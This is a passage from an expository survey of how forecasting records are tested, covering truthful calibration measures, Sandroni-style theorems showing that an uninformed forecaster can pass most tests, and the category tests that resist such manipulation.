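Calibration measures can also be unfair to an informed expert. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a measure truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises the expected error. They describe weather in blocks of three days, where a fair coin toss decides whether the first day is wet, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest expert gives the chance of rain as 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 300 days, the number of wet days among the 100 decided by coin toss typically misses 50 by about 5, and this gap appears in the expert's record as calibration error.

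A dishonest expert can remove the calibration error. If the coin-toss day is wet, she announces 0.5 again for the next day, which she knows will be dry. If it is dry, she waits and announces 0.5 for the third day, which she knows will be wet. Exactly half the days for which she announces 0.5 are then wet, so her error is zero.

To fix this, Haghtalab and colleagues compute the smooth error on a random selection of the days. An expert who doesn't know which past days will count gains little by offsetting them. The expected error of honest forecasting is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest possible. But Bob can do well on this measure too, using a deterministic strategy they give whose total error is at most of order √T on any sequence. They count this as a virtue because they want a standard that forecasters can always meet.

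Perfect truthfulness is possible if the forecaster submits all the forecasts in one batch before seeing any outcomes. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, split the forecasts at a random point between 0 and 1. On each side of the split they add up forecasts minus outcomes and square the sum. They then add the two squares, divide by T² and average over all split points. If the outcomes are independent, the expected error is

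(error measured against the true probabilities) + (1/T²) Σ p_t(1 − p_t),

where p_t is now the true probability of event t. Honesty makes the first term zero, and no report can change the second. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to events with more than two outcomes.

The new measure corrects a serious flaw in ordinary K, which can score an honest expert far worse than someone who always announces 0.5. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and no two are equal. Under ordinary K, the honest expert has an error of at least 1/3, because each forecast is alone in its group, while the constant forecaster has an error near zero. Under the new measure, the honest expert's expected error over T events is about 0.241/T, slightly below the constant forecaster's 0.25/T. Over 1,000 events the difference is only about 0.00001,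 so the measure removes the reason to lie but gives Alice little help in recognising knowledge.

### Why no measure is perfectly truthful day by day

Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that perfect truthfulness is impossible when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. They consider any measure that gives a record of forecasts and outcomes an error of zero or more, and impose two conditions. Both concern records in which each day's pair of forecast and outcome is an independent draw from one distribution:

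- *Completeness:* if the distribution is calibrated, the expected error shrinks to zero as the record grows.
- *Soundness:* if the distribution is miscalibrated, the expected error stays above some positive number.

No measure that meets both conditions is truthful for records of every length, even if Alice requires truthfulness only when the outcomes are independent.

The reason is that an honest expert can be very unlucky. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether it rains on each of the first ten days, and rain is certain on the next ten. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. An honest expert then switches her forecast from 0.5 to 1, which leaves her with ten forecasts of 0.5 and no rain on any of those days. If she instead keeps forecasting 0.5, she ends up with 20 such forecasts, half of them followed by rain, and looks perfectly calibrated. She therefore lowers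 her expected error by lying only when the first ten days are dry.

The example assumes that the measure ignores the order of the days. For the general proof, Gokul and colleagues compare two kinds of record. In the first, which is calibrated, the forecast is always q and it rains with probability q. The second is the same except that the forecast on wet days is 1, which makes it miscalibrated because q appears only on dry days. They change the first into the second one day at a time. If the second has the larger expected error, the change on at least one day must raise the expected error. So after some history, announcing q before certain rain gives a lower expected error than announcing 1. The expert lies after that history and is honest otherwise.

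Let Δ be the difference in expected error between the two kinds of record. The best lie gains at least

((1 − q)^(T−1) / (qT)) × Δ.

With q = 0.5 and 100 days, this is about 3 × 10⁻³² times Δ, because the expert has to wait for such a rare history. Gokul and colleagues choose q close to zero to show that the gain cannot shrink faster than ρ^T for any fixed ρ between 0 and 1.

Weakening the two conditions to cover only constant forecasts does not restore truthfulness if honesty must also be optimal for dependent outcomes. If the chance of rain is always 3/4, the honest forecast's expected error under any truthful measure is at least a third of that of a constant forecast of 1/2. The honest forecast's error therefore cannot vanish unless the constant forecast's error does too. Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in 2026.

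A gain this small hardly matters in practice, and Gokul and colleagues construct a measure that comes very close to truthfulness:

max(S − T^(−α), 0) + T^(−α) × Brier score,

with α between 0 and 1/2. An honest expert's bad luck rarely pushes the smooth error S above the threshold T^(−α), and nobody can expect a better Brier score than hers. For long enough records, her expected error is at most 1 + exp(−T^(1−2α)/64) times that of any other strategy, whatever the process.

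Bob does well on this measure too. With α = 1/4 and 10,000 days, the threshold is 0.1. The deterministic rule of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues keeps the total distance between his forecasts and a perfectly calibrated record to at most 201, so S is at most 2 × 201/10,000, or about 0.04. Because this is below the threshold, the first term is zero on every sequence. His score is then a tenth of his Brier score, and Alice has no pass mark for the Brier score.

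### What calibrated forecasts do guarantee

Gopalan and Hu explain calibration by comparing the real weather with a simulation in which it rains each day with exactly the probability the forecaster announced. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution in the simulation as in reality. If they do, an observer who sees only the pairs, without dates or history, cannot tell whether the weather was real or simulated. For example, if the forecast is always 0.5 and the real weather alternates between wet and dry days, a randomly chosen day is equally likely to be wet or dry in both cases. But an observer who sees the days in order will soon notice that the real weather alternates regularly and the simulated weather does not.

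Ordinary K measures how well the best such observer could tell the two worlds apart. Smooth calibration allows only observers who treat nearby forecasts alike. A stricter measure allows observers who use more information, for example by checking the forecasts separately within many subgroups (multicalibration). But the results on checking rules show that Bob can prepare for extra checks if he knows them in advance.

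Calibration is still valuable to someone who has to act on the forecasts. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 0.9. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, the best rule would be to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 10%. Gopalan and Hu prove that with perfectly calibrated forecasts this is still the best rule that uses the forecast alone, and that the same holds for every decision problem. With imperfect calibration, trusting the forecasts adds at most 2K to the loss in any problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, and at least K² in the worst such problem.

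Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was badly calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate and calibrated model replaced it, the company lost money until the team stopped making the correction.

Bob can offer this guarantee without knowing anything, because the guarantee compares only rules that use his forecasts. If the weather alternates and he forecasts 0.5 every day, a traveller who follows his forecasts always carries her umbrella and loses 0.05 a day on average. That is the best she can do with his forecasts, and much better than the 0.45 she would lose by never carrying it. A forecaster who knew the pattern would reduce her loss to zero.

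## Why almost any test of a forecasting record can be passed by ignorance

The measures so far all compare forecasts with frequencies in some way, so Alice might try a completely different kind of test. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this will not help her. His theorem applies to any rule that turns a finite record of forecasts and outcomes into pass or fail:

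If a test uses a finite number of outcomes and passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities with probability 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows nothing about them can also pass with probability 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes, by randomizing the forecasts in a suitable way.

### A test that lasts one day

Suppose Alice tests Bob on a single forecast of the chance of rain. If he gives rain a chance of 50% or less, he fails if it rains. If he gives it more than 50%, he fails if the day is dry. An informed expert, who reports the true chance of rain, passes at least half the time. For example, if the true chance is 0.3, the expert fails only if it rains, and so passes with probability 0.7. The expert is least likely to pass when the true chance is 0.5, and even then passes with probability 0.5.

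Any fixed forecast fails on one of the two outcomes. But Bob can toss a fair coin and forecast 0 on heads and 1 on tails. He then has a one-half chance of passing whether or not it rains, which is all the test guarantees an expert.

Bob's chance of passing matches only the expert's worst-case chance. If the true chance of rain is 0.9, the expert passes 90% of the time and Bob passes 50% of the time, so a pass is some evidence of knowledge. This evidence nearly disappears when Alice makes ε small to avoid rejecting real experts. If Bob passes with probability at least 95%, an informed expert is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely to pass as he is.

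With only one day of weather and ε = 5%, Bob doesn't need the coin. Alice may fail him on a wet day only if he gave rain a chance of 5% or less, and on a dry day only if he gave it 95% or more. If he says 50%, he is certain to pass. Foster and Vohra remark that a one-day test can hardly avoid passing everyone. On a longer record, Alice can reject more theories, because each theory makes some sequences very unlikely, but Bob also has more theories to randomise over.

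### The proof

The proof uses the same kind of game as the minimax proof for calibration, except that Bob wins if the test passes him. Nature picks the weather for n days, Bob picks a theory, and both may randomise.

Suppose first that Bob knows Nature's lottery. For example, Nature might toss a fair coin once, then give every day a 90% chance of rain after heads and a 10% chance after tails. Bob can work out the chance of rain after any history. On the first day it is 0.5. If the first day is wet, the coin came up heads with probability 0.9, so the chance of rain on the second day is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Continuing in this way gives him a complete theory, which is the true theory of the weather this lottery produces. The test passes a true theory with probability at least 1 − ε, so Bob passes with at least that probability.

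This works for every lottery that Nature could announce, so the minimax theorem again gives Bob a single lottery over theories that does as well against all of them. Nature's lotteries include those that pick one sequence with certainty, so Bob passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem requires a finite game, and Bob has infinitely many theories. With a fixed deadline, however, he needs only finitely many, because theories that pass on the same set of sequences are interchangeable. Two days have four possible sequences, which form 16 different sets. For n days there are at most 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets, and Bob needs just one theory for each set that occurs. This argument would work even if Alice could see Bob's whole theory, as long as she had to decide by a fixed date. Sandroni used Ky Fan's more general minimax theorem. Pomatto states the result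 for tests whose deadline may depend on the theory, where Bob's guarantee becomes 1 − ε − δ for any δ above zero.

Foster and Vohra see a deeper reason for the result in the fact that a lottery over data-generating processes is itself a data-generating process. If Nature had a lottery that Bob could not beat, and he learned what it was, he could announce it as his theory. Alice would then have to pass him, because she has promised to pass every true theory without ruling any out in advance.

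### Tests with no deadline

With a deadline, Alice has to pass Bob if she hasn't rejected him by then. She may prefer a test with no deadline, which lets her reject him on any day, for example when the likelihood ratio of a rival theory to his reaches 20. Olszewski and Sandroni extend the theorem to such tests in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*. If a future-independent test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, Bob can pass it for ever with probability 1 − ε − δ, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs, again for any δ above zero.

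The minimax step is harder here because the game is infinite, and the step can fail in infinite games. Suppose Bob and an opponent each name a whole number, and the larger number wins. If Bob knew his opponent's lottery, he could name a number large enough to win 99% of the time. But no lottery of his own does well against every number the opponent might name.

Fan's theorem excludes such games by imposing two main conditions. The first is compactness, which roughly means that any endless list of Bob's strategies must contain some that close in on a strategy he can play. The whole numbers fail this condition because they run off to infinity. The second is a form of continuity, which requires that when strategies close in on a limit, the chance of rejection does not jump up at the limit. The one-day test violates this condition. If it rains, the forecasts 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on all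 pass, but they close in on 0.5, which fails.

Olszewski and Sandroni restore continuity by limiting Bob to a finite list of forecasts each day. A sequence of theories then converges to a limit only if the theories eventually make exactly the same forecasts as the limit theory on the first day, then on the first two days, and so on. If the test rejects the limit theory, it does so at some date, and because the test is future-independent, it must also reject every theory that has made the same forecasts up to that date. The chance of rejection therefore can't jump up at the limit. The finite lists also make Bob's set of strategies compact.

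With a finite list Bob has to round his forecasts, so he can no longer reply to a known lottery with the exact probabilities. The lists must therefore get finer over time. Suppose he rounds by at most 0.004 on the first day and halves that limit each day after that. If two simulations use the same random numbers, one with the exact probabilities and the other with the rounded ones, the chance that their weather ever differs is at most 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.001 + ... = 0.008. If the rounded theory were true, Bob would pass with probability at least 1 − ε, so in the actual weather he passes with probability at least 1 − ε − 0.008. He can make this loss, which accounts for the δ in the theorem, as small as he likes by using finer lists.

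The result still holds if Alice asks Bob every day for the probabilities of all possible weather over the coming week or year. To stop him, she has to give up another property of the test. A test that rejects everyone is future-independent and impossible to manipulate, but it also rejects every informed expert. If she gives up future-independence instead and uses Bob's whole theory, including his forecasts for the distant future, the test can pass the true theory and still be impossible to manipulate.

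### Verdicts that take for ever

Some tests give no verdict at any finite date. For example, if calibration means that frequencies converge to the forecasts in the long run, no finite record can settle whether Bob is calibrated. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) proves that Bob can pass these tests too, provided the test is a Borel function. This roughly means that Alice can build it from conditions on finitely many days using "and", "or" and "not" countably many times. The usual calibration and likelihood tests are all Borel.

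Without a finite date for rejection, the chance of rejection can be discontinuous, so Fan's theorem no longer applies. Shmaya instead uses a game in which Bob chooses a forecast and Nature chooses the weather simultaneously each day, then each sees the other's choice. Donald Martin proved in 1998, as Blackwell had conjectured, that the minimax theorem holds for such infinite games if the payoff is a Borel function, so it does not matter which player commits to a strategy first. If Bob knows Nature's strategy, he can reply as before by calculating each day's chance of rain and rounding it. Since the game lets Nature react to Bob's past forecasts, he can pass even if the weather depends on them.

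Shmaya's theorem covers verdicts at infinity, but only for tests that use just the forecasts Bob actually made. Olszewski and Sandroni's earlier theorem is still needed because it allows tests that also use what he would have forecast by now if the weather had been different.

Shmaya also found a test that passes the truth and that Bob cannot manipulate. The axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, implies that there is an uncountable set M of weather sequences such that any process that gives probability zero to every single sequence also gives probability zero to M. The test fails Bob if the actual sequence lies in M and his forecasts gave that sequence probability zero. An informed expert passes with probability one. Bob's lottery over theories averages to a single process, which can give positive probability to only countably many sequences. M is uncountable, so it contains sequences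 on which he is certain to fail. Alice can't use this test, however, because the axiom implies that M exists but provides no way to check whether a sequence belongs to it.

Shmaya's other counterexample uses an ordinary Borel test, but the forecasts are about an event that is never settled by any finite date. Every day Alice asks Bob for the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days. She passes him if his answers converge to 1 when it does and to 0 when it does not. An informed expert again passes with probability one, but Bob cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of passing. An adversary who knows how Bob randomizes his answers can keep the weather dry until a day when Bob is at least 50% likely to answer below 0.5, then make it rain once and start again. If such days keep coming, it rains infinitely often, but Bob has at least a 50% chance of answering below 0.5 infinitely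 often and so failing. If they stop, it stays dry forever, and he has at least a 50% chance of failing because he answers 0.5 or more infinitely often.

### Likelihood tests

A likelihood test compares Bob's theory with a rival theory. If Alice chooses the rival in advance and Bob knows which one she chose, he can announce the same theory as his own. The likelihood ratio then stays at 1, so Alice never has a reason to reject him.

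Olszewski and Sandroni consider a harder version, in which the rival's forecasts depend on Bob's. The rival adds a fixed amount to each of Bob's forecasts of 0.5 or less and subtracts the same amount from those above 0.5. If the amount is 0.1, the rival's forecast is 0.4 when Bob's is 0.3, and 0.6 when Bob's is 0.7. Alice rejects Bob unless the ratio of the rival's likelihood to Bob's tends to zero.

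An informed expert passes the test. If the chance of rain is always 0.3 and the expert says so, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 on wet days and by 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 on dry ones, so it typically shrinks by about 2% a day. Olszewski and Sandroni show that Alice can make the test stricter, so that any rejection happens at a finite date, and still pass an informed expert with high probability. Their theorem applies to the stricter test, so Bob can pass both. They use the same method for calibration tests with any countable list of checking rules.

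Here Bob can find a suitable lottery by hand. Every day he tosses a fair coin to choose between the forecasts 0.5 and 0.501, for which the rival says 0.6 and 0.401:

| Bob's forecast | Rival's forecast | Change in the ratio if wet | Change in the ratio if dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 |
| 0.501 | 0.401 | × 0.8 | × 1.2 |

Whatever the weather, the ratio is equally likely to rise or fall by about a fifth each day. One rise and one fall multiply it by about 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it tends to zero. After 1,000 days it is typically about one billionth, and the data seem to favour Bob's theory over the rival by a billion to one, although he knows nothing about the weather.

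Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer showed that Bob can also keep the gambler whose wealth is the likelihood ratio, or anyone else who bets against him at the odds he announces, from getting rich, as *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) explains. The gambler has to reveal the betting strategy in advance, and Bob has to be able to hide his exact forecast until the outcome is known. The proof is again a minimax argument. If Bob knew the day's chance of rain, he could announce it and make the bet fair. *Defensive forecasting* shows that Bob doesn't need to randomise at all if the gambler's stakes change continuously with the forecast.

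### Experts who have to lie

Olszewski and Sandroni point out that the theorem can hold even if Alice uses a test that honest experts sometimes fail. The proof requires only that, whatever the process, an expert who knows it can announce some theory, honest or not, that passes with probability at least 1 − ε. Bob's reply to a known lottery is then whatever theory such an expert would announce.

In an example from Pomatto, Alice tests a forecaster, Bob, against a benchmark theory that gives every sequence of outcomes over n days a positive probability. She passes Bob if his theory gave the observed sequence a higher probability than the benchmark did. If the benchmark is true, an expert who honestly reports it is certain to fail, because the two probabilities are equal.

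The expert can pass by declaring one sequence impossible and scaling up the probabilities of the others. Suppose the benchmark is a fair coin toss on each of two days, so every sequence has probability 1/4. The expert rules out two wet days and gives each of the other three sequences a probability of 1/3. In daily forecasts, this means a 1/3 chance of rain on the first day, followed by 0 if that day is wet and 1/2 if it is dry. The expert beats the benchmark unless both days are wet.

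On a longer record of n days, the expert rules out the least likely sequence, whose probability is at most 1/2ⁿ. Bob doesn't know which sequence that is, so he rules one out at random. Whatever the weather, he fails with probability 1/2ⁿ, which after ten days is less than one in a thousand.

### Random and secret tests

Alice could also hide her test by picking it at random from a list. Suppose Bob knows the list and the odds, but not which test she picked. Foster and Vohra note that he can treat this as a mixture of known tests. If every test on the list passes a forecaster who gives the true probabilities with high probability, so does the mixture, and the proof works as before with Bob's average chance of passing as the payoff. For calibration tests whose checking rules use only past outcomes, Lehrer found a forecasting rule that needs no randomisation. For every sequence of outcomes,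 this rule has probability one of passing the test Alice draws.

Choosing from a short list of tests gives Alice little protection, even if Bob doesn't know how likely she is to use each one. Suppose she has ten finite tests, each of which passes true forecasts with probability 99.9%. Bob can prepare as if all ten were equally likely, which keeps his average chance of failing at or below 0.1% on every sequence. His chance of failing any given test is therefore at most ten times that, or 1%.

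But Bob can't prepare for every possible test. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives an example with two days of weather and four tests, one for each possible sequence. The wet–wet test fails Bob only if both days are wet and his theory gave that sequence a probability below 5/8. A true theory fails each test with probability below 5/8, so it passes with probability at least 3/8.

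A theory can give a probability of 5/8 or more to only one of the four sequences. So however Bob randomises, there is some sequence to which his theory gives that much probability at most 1/4 of the time. If Alice uses the test for that sequence and the weather follows it, Bob passes with probability at most 1/4. He can do even worse on infinite records. A theory can give a probability of half or more to at most two sequences, and there are uncountably many. So whatever lottery Bob uses to pick his theory, some sequence almost never gets that much, and Alice could have built her test around it.

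Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, reconcile these two facts by asking whether the worst-case weather may depend on Alice's draw. In the two-day example, suppose Alice draws one of the four tests at random and Bob picks one of the four sequences at random and declares it certain. If the weather does not depend on her draw, Bob fails only if she has drawn the test for the sequence that occurs and he has picked a different one. This happens with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so he passes about 81% of the time, whichever sequence occurs. If the weather always follows the sequence whose test she has drawn, he passes only 25% of the time.

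They prove the same contrast for a random likelihood test on infinite records. For almost every test that Alice could draw, there are weather sequences on which Bob is almost certain to fail. But he can randomise so that, on any given sequence, he has a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing a theory that almost all of her possible tests would pass. Olszewski and Sandroni think the second result is the better guide to whether he can manipulate the test, because Bob knows the odds of Alice's draw and of his own, and is uncertain only about the weather. Even a very cautious Bob would therefore accept a contract that penalised him for failing.

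If Alice hides even the odds with which she picks her test, Bob can no longer guarantee his chance of passing, but she still can't be sure of catching him. To catch him, she would have to know how he randomises, and the weather would have to follow a sequence he had neglected. In the two-day example, suppose Alice may use any test that passes the truth with probability at least 3/8. If Bob correctly anticipates how she chooses, he can guarantee himself a chance of about 3/8 or more of passing. If she correctly anticipates how he randomises, she can find a test that holds his worst-case chance to 1/4. The game therefore has no equilibrium when they choose at the same time, and Alice gains from secrecy only if Bob guesses wrongly about how she picks her test.

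## Asking for the whole theory instead of one forecast at a time

Alice can ask Bob for his whole theory before the first day, with a forecast after every possible history. His rule for the average-forecast test, for example, keeps the running total of forecasts minus outcomes near zero. He starts with a forecast of 0.5, then forecasts rain with certainty for as long as the rain lasts if the first day is wet, or rules out rain for as long as it stays dry if the first day is dry. As a complete theory, the rule gives a 50% chance that it will rain every day forever and a 50% chance that it will never rain. Alice can see that this is absurd before any data come in.

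However, asking for a theory does not stop Bob from randomising. He can roll all his dice in advance, which turns any randomised forecasting rule into a complete theory. It also doesn't help Alice much to see what he would have forecast so far if the weather had been different, or what he forecasts for the coming week or year, because he can still pass future-independent tests that use these forecasts. To gain anything, Alice has to let her verdict depend on what the theory implies about the whole infinite future.

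### Small sets that have probability one

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, first looked for an ideal test, which would pass the true theory with probability one and every false theory with probability zero, but no such test exists. Suppose Bob announces that every day is a fair coin toss. Alice has to pass him on some sequences of weather in case he is right, but the true process might be certain to produce one of those sequences. Bob's theory would then be false, but he would certainly pass.

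They therefore weakened the requirement slightly and asked that a false theory fail with probability one under all but a "small" set of data-generating processes. Alice does not know the probabilities, so they could not use probability to define "small" and used a definition from topology instead.

A set of weather sequences is *nowhere dense* if any finite record can be followed by some finite run of further weather that rules out the set for good. A set is of *first category* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Such a set is small in the sense that an adversary who controls the weather can escape all of these nowhere dense sets, one after another.

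A first-category set can still have probability one. Under the fair-coin theory, the frequency of rain settles at one half with probability one. The set of sequences on which the frequency stays between 0.4 and 0.6 from day 100 onwards is nowhere dense, because a long enough dry spell will push the frequency below 0.4 whatever has happened before. The same is true for any other starting day. Every sequence whose frequency settles at one half belongs to one of these sets, so all such sequences together form a first-category set.

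Dekel and Feinberg use the fact that every theory gives probability one to some first-category set, meaning one that is small in the topological sense. Alice passes Bob only if the weather falls in the set for his theory, so an informed expert passes with probability one. Dekel and Feinberg also prove that, for any such set, the processes that give it positive probability form a first-category set themselves. If Bob announces a single false theory, he therefore fails with probability one under "most" processes, in that same sense.

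### A test that nobody can apply

This protects Alice against a single false theory but not necessarily against a lottery over theories. Sandroni pointed out that Bob could manipulate some such tests by randomising. In response, Dekel and Feinberg's *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (2005) gave a version that prevents this. It uses a *Lusin set*, an uncountable set of sequences that shares only countably many members with any first-category set. Alice removes from each theory's passing set every member of the Lusin set to which the theory gives probability zero. This removes only countably many sequences, so an informed expert still passes. Bob is certain to fail on all but countably many members of the Lusin set, for the same reason as in Shmaya's test with the set M, which Shmaya adapted from this one.

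Nikolai Lusin showed in 1914 that such sets exist if the continuum hypothesis is true. According to this hypothesis, no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all sequences of 0s and 1s. The hypothesis makes it possible to order the closed nowhere dense sets so that each has only countably many before it, and then to pick, at each step, a new sequence outside all the earlier sets. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the hypothesis.

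Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate the drawback with a simple case in *A Nonmanipulable Test*. Bob forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, and the weather repeats the pattern wet, wet, dry forever. Under Dekel and Feinberg's test, no researcher can work out whether Alice rejects him. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed a test that gives a definite answer in such cases and does not need the continuum hypothesis.

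### The global category test

They call it the global category test. Alice applies it as follows:

1. Before seeing the theory, she writes down an infinite list of reference sequences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, chosen so that every finite record is the beginning of at least one of them.
2. For each pair of whole numbers k and i, she finds the first day t by which the theory gives a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i) to weather that matches sᵢ up to day t but departs from it later. All sequences that match sᵢ up to that day form its neighbourhood for k.
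3. She rejects the theory if the weather is not itself on the list and if, for every k, it lies in the neighbourhood of at least one reference sequence.

A suitable day always exists, because the chance that the weather departs from sᵢ only after day t shrinks to zero as t grows.

For example, the list could contain all sequences with finitely many wet days. One way to order them is to write i − 1 in binary with the lowest digit first and read the digits as weather. Under the fair-coin theory, any particular record of t days has probability 1/2^t, so the neighbourhood of sᵢ consists of the sequences that share its first k + i outcomes. For k = 1 the first five are:

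| i | Reference sequence | Weather in the neighbourhood begins | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0000000... | 00 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1000000... | 100 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0100000... | 0100 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1100000... | 11000 | 1/32 |
| 5 | 0010000... | 001000 | 1/64 |

The probabilities in the full list add up to 1/2. For k = 10 they add up to 1/1,024, and for general k to 1/2^k. The expert fails only if the weather lies in one of the neighbourhoods for every k. Under the fair-coin theory, the chance of this is below 1/2^k for every k, so it is zero. The same calculation works for any other theory, so an informed expert passes with probability one.

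The weather that fails the fair-coin theory on this list has enormous dry spells. If it rains on day 1 and stays dry through day 3, the record matches the first three outcomes of s₂, as k = 1 requires. If it rains again on day 4, the record begins like s₁₀, and eight dry days through day 12 satisfy k = 2. If it then rains on day 13, the record begins like s₄₁₀₆, and it has to stay dry through day 4,109 to satisfy k = 3. If it rains on day 4,110, the next dry spell has to last until a day whose number has more than 1,200 digits.

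Under this test, Alice passes the fair-coin theory when the weather repeats wet, wet, dry, even though it rains on two days out of three. For k = 1, every neighbourhood on this list requires at least two dry days in a row, and this weather never has them. A calibration test would quickly catch the error. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that Alice can combine the global category test with any other test that informed experts are certain to pass. The combination is still fair to those experts, and Bob still can't manipulate it.

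### How forecasts for other weather affect the verdict

Alice can adapt the test so that any rejection comes at a finite date if she accepts a small risk of failing an informed expert. For example, she can fix k = 5 and reject the theory as soon as the weather enters a neighbourhood and then departs from its reference sequence. An informed expert then fails with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

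One theory might give rain a 50% chance every day. Another might do the same unless the first six days are all dry, in which case it predicts no rain from then on. If the weather is dry for five days and then wet, both theories will have given rain a 50% chance on all six days. Under this version of the test, Alice rejects only the theory that would have predicted endless dry weather after a sixth dry day.

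This is because the two theories give different probabilities to departures from s₁, the sequence that is dry for ever. Under the fair-coin theory, rain is certain to come eventually, even after five dry days, so the probability of matching s₁ for five days and departing later is 1/32. Alice allows 1/64 for s₁, so she needs a sixth dry day. The other theory gives half of that 1/32 to weather that stays dry for ever, which leaves 1/64 for a later departure, so its neighbourhood starts after five days. The verdict depends on a forecast for a history that never happened, so the test is not prequential.

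Olszewski and Sandroni also turn the idea into a likelihood test, constructing the rival from Bob's own theory by shifting probability towards the weather on which the theory fails. For each whole number m, they take a finite-date version of the test that the theory fails with probability at most 1/(m + 1)³, and calculate the theory's predictions given that it fails. Conditioning on failure multiplies the probability of any failing record by at least (m + 1)³. The rival is a mixture of these predictions with weights 1/(m(m + 1)), so on weather that fails every version, the likelihood ratio of the rival to Bob's theory eventually exceeds every m. Bob could beat the earlier likelihood tests because the rival depended only on forecasts he had already made, whereas this rival also depends on all the forecasts he has committed himself to for the future.

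### Why every lottery fails on some weather

Suppose Bob tosses a coin to choose between the fair-coin theory and a theory in which every day has a 10% chance of rain. With k = 5, six dry days put the weather in the neighbourhood of s₁ for the fair-coin theory. Dry days are more likely under the other theory, so it takes 40 of them, because 0.9⁴⁰ is the first power of 0.9 below 1/64. After 40 dry days, the weather is in the neighbourhood for both theories, so it no longer matters which one Bob chose.

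An adversary can use the same trick against a lottery over infinitely many theories, even though no single day may be late enough for all of them. For each reference sequence sᵢ and whole numbers k and l, the adversary picks a day so late that the neighbourhood has started by then for all but a share 1/2^(k+i+l) of Bob's lottery. Over all i and k, the shares left out add up to at most 1/2^l. The adversary then keeps the weather dry until the chosen day, lets it rain once, follows the new reference sequence for much longer, and so on with ever larger k and l. On the resulting weather, Bob's chance of passing is below 1/2^l for every l, so he is certain to fail.

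The adversary needs to know the probabilities Bob used to draw his theory, but not which theory he drew. Bob fails on most weather sequences in the topological sense, since the sequences on which he has any chance of passing form a first-category set.

### Weather that may never happen

Topologically large sets can be extremely improbable. For example, the sequences on which Alice rejects the fair-coin theory form a topologically large set, but they have probability zero if the weather really is a series of fair coin tosses.

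Dekel and Feinberg acknowledge that, for any process that gives probability zero to every single sequence, the sequences on which their test is guaranteed to catch Bob together have probability zero. In defence of the topological definition, they cite a theorem that Wacław Sierpiński proved in 1934. If the continuum hypothesis is true, a one-to-one rearrangement of the numbers between 0 and 1 turns the sets of probability zero under the uniform distribution into the first-category sets and vice versa. Set theory therefore gives no reason to prefer one kind of smallness to the other. But Bob wants to know how likely he is to be caught, which the topological definition does not measure. Dekel and Feinberg are also somewhat concerned that a single sequence of outcomes should reveal so much about a theory, and call this "a very strong and surprising result, perhaps too strong".

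Olszewski and Sandroni prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that Alice can't remove the problem with a cleverer test. Suppose her test passes the truth with high probability. Even if it uses the whole theory and unlimited data, Bob can prepare for any finite list of data-generating processes. He can choose a lottery such that, whichever process on the list produces the weather, the weather will almost certainly be of a kind on which he is likely to pass. If he can list a hundred processes that cover everything he thinks might happen, he can be nearly sure to pass whichever of them is true.

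To do this, he replaces Alice's test with an approximation that accepts or rejects each theory by a fixed date. The approximation is so close that, for any theory, each process on his list gives a probability of at most 0.01% to weather on which the real test rejects the theory but the approximation doesn't. Because the approximation has fixed dates, he can manipulate it on every sequence. His chance of failing the real test is more than one percentage point higher only on a set of sequences that has a probability of at most 0.01%/1% = 1% under each process on the list.

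In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that the global category test is likely to catch an uninformed forecaster, or that a passing theory must be close to the truth. They also do not confidently recommend using the test. A very cautious Bob, who judges his prospects by the worst possible weather, would avoid it if failing carried a large enough penalty. A bolder Bob, who doubts such weather will come, might take it anyway.

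### No date by which Alice will know

Alice can't set an upper limit in advance on how long it will take to catch Bob. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if a test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, then for any number of days m and any δ above zero, Bob has a lottery that keeps him from being rejected through day m with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever the weather. This result applies to the global category test too. If informed experts pass with probability 99%, for example, Bob can keep his reputation for ten years with probability at least 98.9%.

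The proof shortens the test by counting only rejections that happen by day m. The shortened test is at least as likely to pass an informed expert as the original, and it has a fixed deadline, so the minimax argument applies even though Alice sees the whole theory.

Bob has to choose m before he announces his theory, and his guarantee ends on day m. He can't avoid this by planning for an ever more distant date. As m grows, some of his lotteries approach a limiting lottery, but if the test is non-manipulable, the limiting lottery fails on some weather, leaving him almost no chance of surviving to a late enough date. A tiny change in a lottery's odds can therefore make the difference between near-certain survival to day m and near-certain rejection by then.

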